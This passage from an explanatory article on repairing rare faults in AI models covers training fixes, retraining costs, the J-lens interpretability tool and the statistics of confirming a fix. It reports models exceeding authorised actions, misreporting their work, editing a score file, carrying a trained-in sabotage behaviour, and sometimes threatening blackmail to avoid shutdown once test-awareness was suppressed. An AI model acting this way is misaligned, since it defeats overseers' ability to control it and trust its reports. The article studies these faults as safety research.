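The tests for side effects were also limited. The researchers rejected a method if it clearly lowered the model's score in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They counted a drop as clear only if the 95% confidence intervals before and after training didn't overlap, so a model that originally scored 60% on 1,000 questions could lose nearly six percentage points and still pass. The researchers acknowledge that their methods may have harmed abilities they didn't measure.

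Repairing one learned fault can make another worse. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Africa and Mani of consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer when irrelevant details of a prompt change. This training can reduce sycophancy, but it can also reinforce bad tendencies the model already has. Training on a narrow task can also have unexpected effects on other behavior. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to code.

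For this reason, when Chen and colleagues moved to a much larger model, they had the agent treat all ten faults together and rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt used only about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on a simulated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. This is encouraging for known faults, but the researchers did not test whether the repairs would last through extensive later training on other tasks.

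The agents also need a benchmark to improve on. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as an unsolved problem, and suggest training another model to predict which of these a new model is likely to have. Their results therefore show that common, well-described faults are becoming easier to repair, but provide little evidence about one-in-a-million faults.

The most expensive repair is to train the model again with different data or a different method. At $2 per GPU-hour, Llama 3's 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs would cost about $41 million, compared with about $1 for one of the agents' half-hour attempts on a much smaller model. Retraining can remove a cause in the original data, but it produces a new model, which may have new faults. The old model's service record is only indirect evidence about the new one, so developers have to repeat every test.

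### What happened to GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's recent models show how a repair can succeed on one test and then fail to last. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the targets it had permission to attack. Without the safeguards used in public products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and its successor in 0%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The company had changed everything from the original training data to how it graded the model's responses, and described this as a significant step forward.

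A fault can remain even when a test finds no failures. If there are none in 300 trials, the 3/n rule still allows a failure rate of about 1%. Six days after releasing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". In another test, the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, as reported in Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

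In late September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes exceeded its instructions without checking with the user and didn't always accurately report what it had done. It was more deceptive than its predecessor, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Mint reports that OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on hard tasks, and had to balance persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions.

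This is a plausible example of an improvement making a different fault worse. An agent that keeps trying will reach the limits of what it is authorized to do more often than one that gives up early. But OpenAI hasn't shown that persistence caused the whole problem, and such a trade-off may be avoidable.

On 17 November OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had also resumed training its most capable systems after a pause, with their internet access cut off. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of its behaviour but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. OpenAI also found the model easier to trick into answering harmful requests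 and adjusted which requests it refuses, but thezvi says this only partly solved the problem.

OpenAI had a model it was willing to release, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks after announcing that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. That is fast compared with repairs to a bridge or a reactor. But one of the main complaints about GPT-6.1 Astra was how it reported its work, and GPT-6.2 Astra still had a weakness there. The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra were common enough for testers to find before release, so the case is better evidence about how hard faults are to repair than about rare faults.

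### What engineers can see inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal activity represents. If they could recognise a fault in that activity, they might find it before it causes a bad response.

A language model processes text through a series of layers, and the activity in each layer is a long list of numbers. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, that translates some of this activity into words. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

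J_ℓ = the average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ,

where h_ℓ is the activity in that layer and h_final is the activity in the last layer, from which the model chooses its words. This measures how a small change in layer ℓ tends to affect the model's present and later words, averaged over 1,000 prompts. Applying J_ℓ to the activity at a particular moment gives a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say, even if it never says them.

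Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes several tests of the lens on Claude. In one, researchers asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, and the lens showed "spider" before Claude answered "8". When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6", so the pattern was helping to produce the answer.

The lens also revealed signs of misbehaviour. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked it to improve a system's performance score, and the model edited the score file instead. As it wrote the false values, the lens showed the word "manipulation". In another test, researchers examined a model that their colleagues had trained to sabotage code. At the start of its responses to ordinary programming requests, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud", even when the code looked normal. The lens showed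 no such words for an unmodified model.

The sabotage result is the most promising for rare faults, because an inspector could have become suspicious without seeing any sabotage. But that model had learned a consistent bad behavior, and a model that gives the wrong dose of one medicine once in a million responses may have no internal pattern that marks the answer as wrong.

The lens also captures less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity, and it works mainly with concepts that the model can express in a single unit of text, usually one word. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then named the language as French but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. A fault in a well-practised skill such as continuing a text might be just as hard to see or change with the lens.

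Interpretability can also expose weak tests. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It never threatened blackmail, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" in its internal activity. When researchers suppressed these patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. Engineers had a similar problem with the faulty chips that made fewer errors when researchers checked them more often.

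The same research suggests a way to check whether a repair has worked as intended. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and in those cases the lens showed words such as "honest" and "integrity". Removing the patterns behind those words undid most of the improvement, which is good evidence that the training had worked through them.

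Most of these results come from Anthropic's study of its own models, whose parameters outsiders can't examine. Anthropic has released code for the method, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. The reproduction confirms that others can use the method, but not that it would find an unknown fault in a model as large as Claude.

### What carries over from pumps and bridges?

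Some of the reasons rare failures are hard to repair don't apply to AI models. Developers can inspect and replace a model's parameters without opening a casing or cutting through a wall. They are also less likely to get out of practice, because they change their models often. For example, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year.

Models are also easier to test than pumps in one important way, because every copy of a model has the same parameters. Developers can test the parameters their customers will use, whereas engineers who have tested 1,000 pumps may still find a bad bearing in the next one. However, customers' requests may differ from the test prompts, and that difference is harder to measure than the wear on a bearing.

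Hidden failures and the difficulty of confirming a repair both carry over to AI models. Suppose developers want to show with 95% confidence that they have cut a fault's rate to a tenth. If the original rate was one in 100, they need about 3,000 responses without the fault, which cost $30 at a cent each. If it was one in a million, they need about 30 million, which cost $300,000. In this respect, a rarer fault is more expensive to repair, as Adams's joke suggests.

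Developers can spend less on testing if they know which requests trigger the fault. If one request produces a dangerous answer 10% of the time, about 300 faultless attempts after a repair will show that the rate for that request has fallen below 1%. But the model may still fail on similar requests. Chen and colleagues found that methods tuned on a single benchmark did not carry over well to others.

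The owner of 1,000 pumps has to pay for each repair separately, but a developer can repair a model once and copy the result to every server. In the example at the start, the fault would produce about 36,500 dangerous answers a year, so spending $300,000 to confirm a repair would cost about $8 for each dangerous answer in that year.

Because users share copies of the same model, a bad update reaches all of them, whereas a bad repair to one pump in a fleet of 1,000 leaves the other 999 working. Developers can limit the damage by releasing an update to a small share of users first. This works well for a fault as common as GPT-4o's sycophancy, if someone is looking for it. But if a fault affects one response in a million, there is about a 90% chance that it won't appear in a trial of 100,000 responses.
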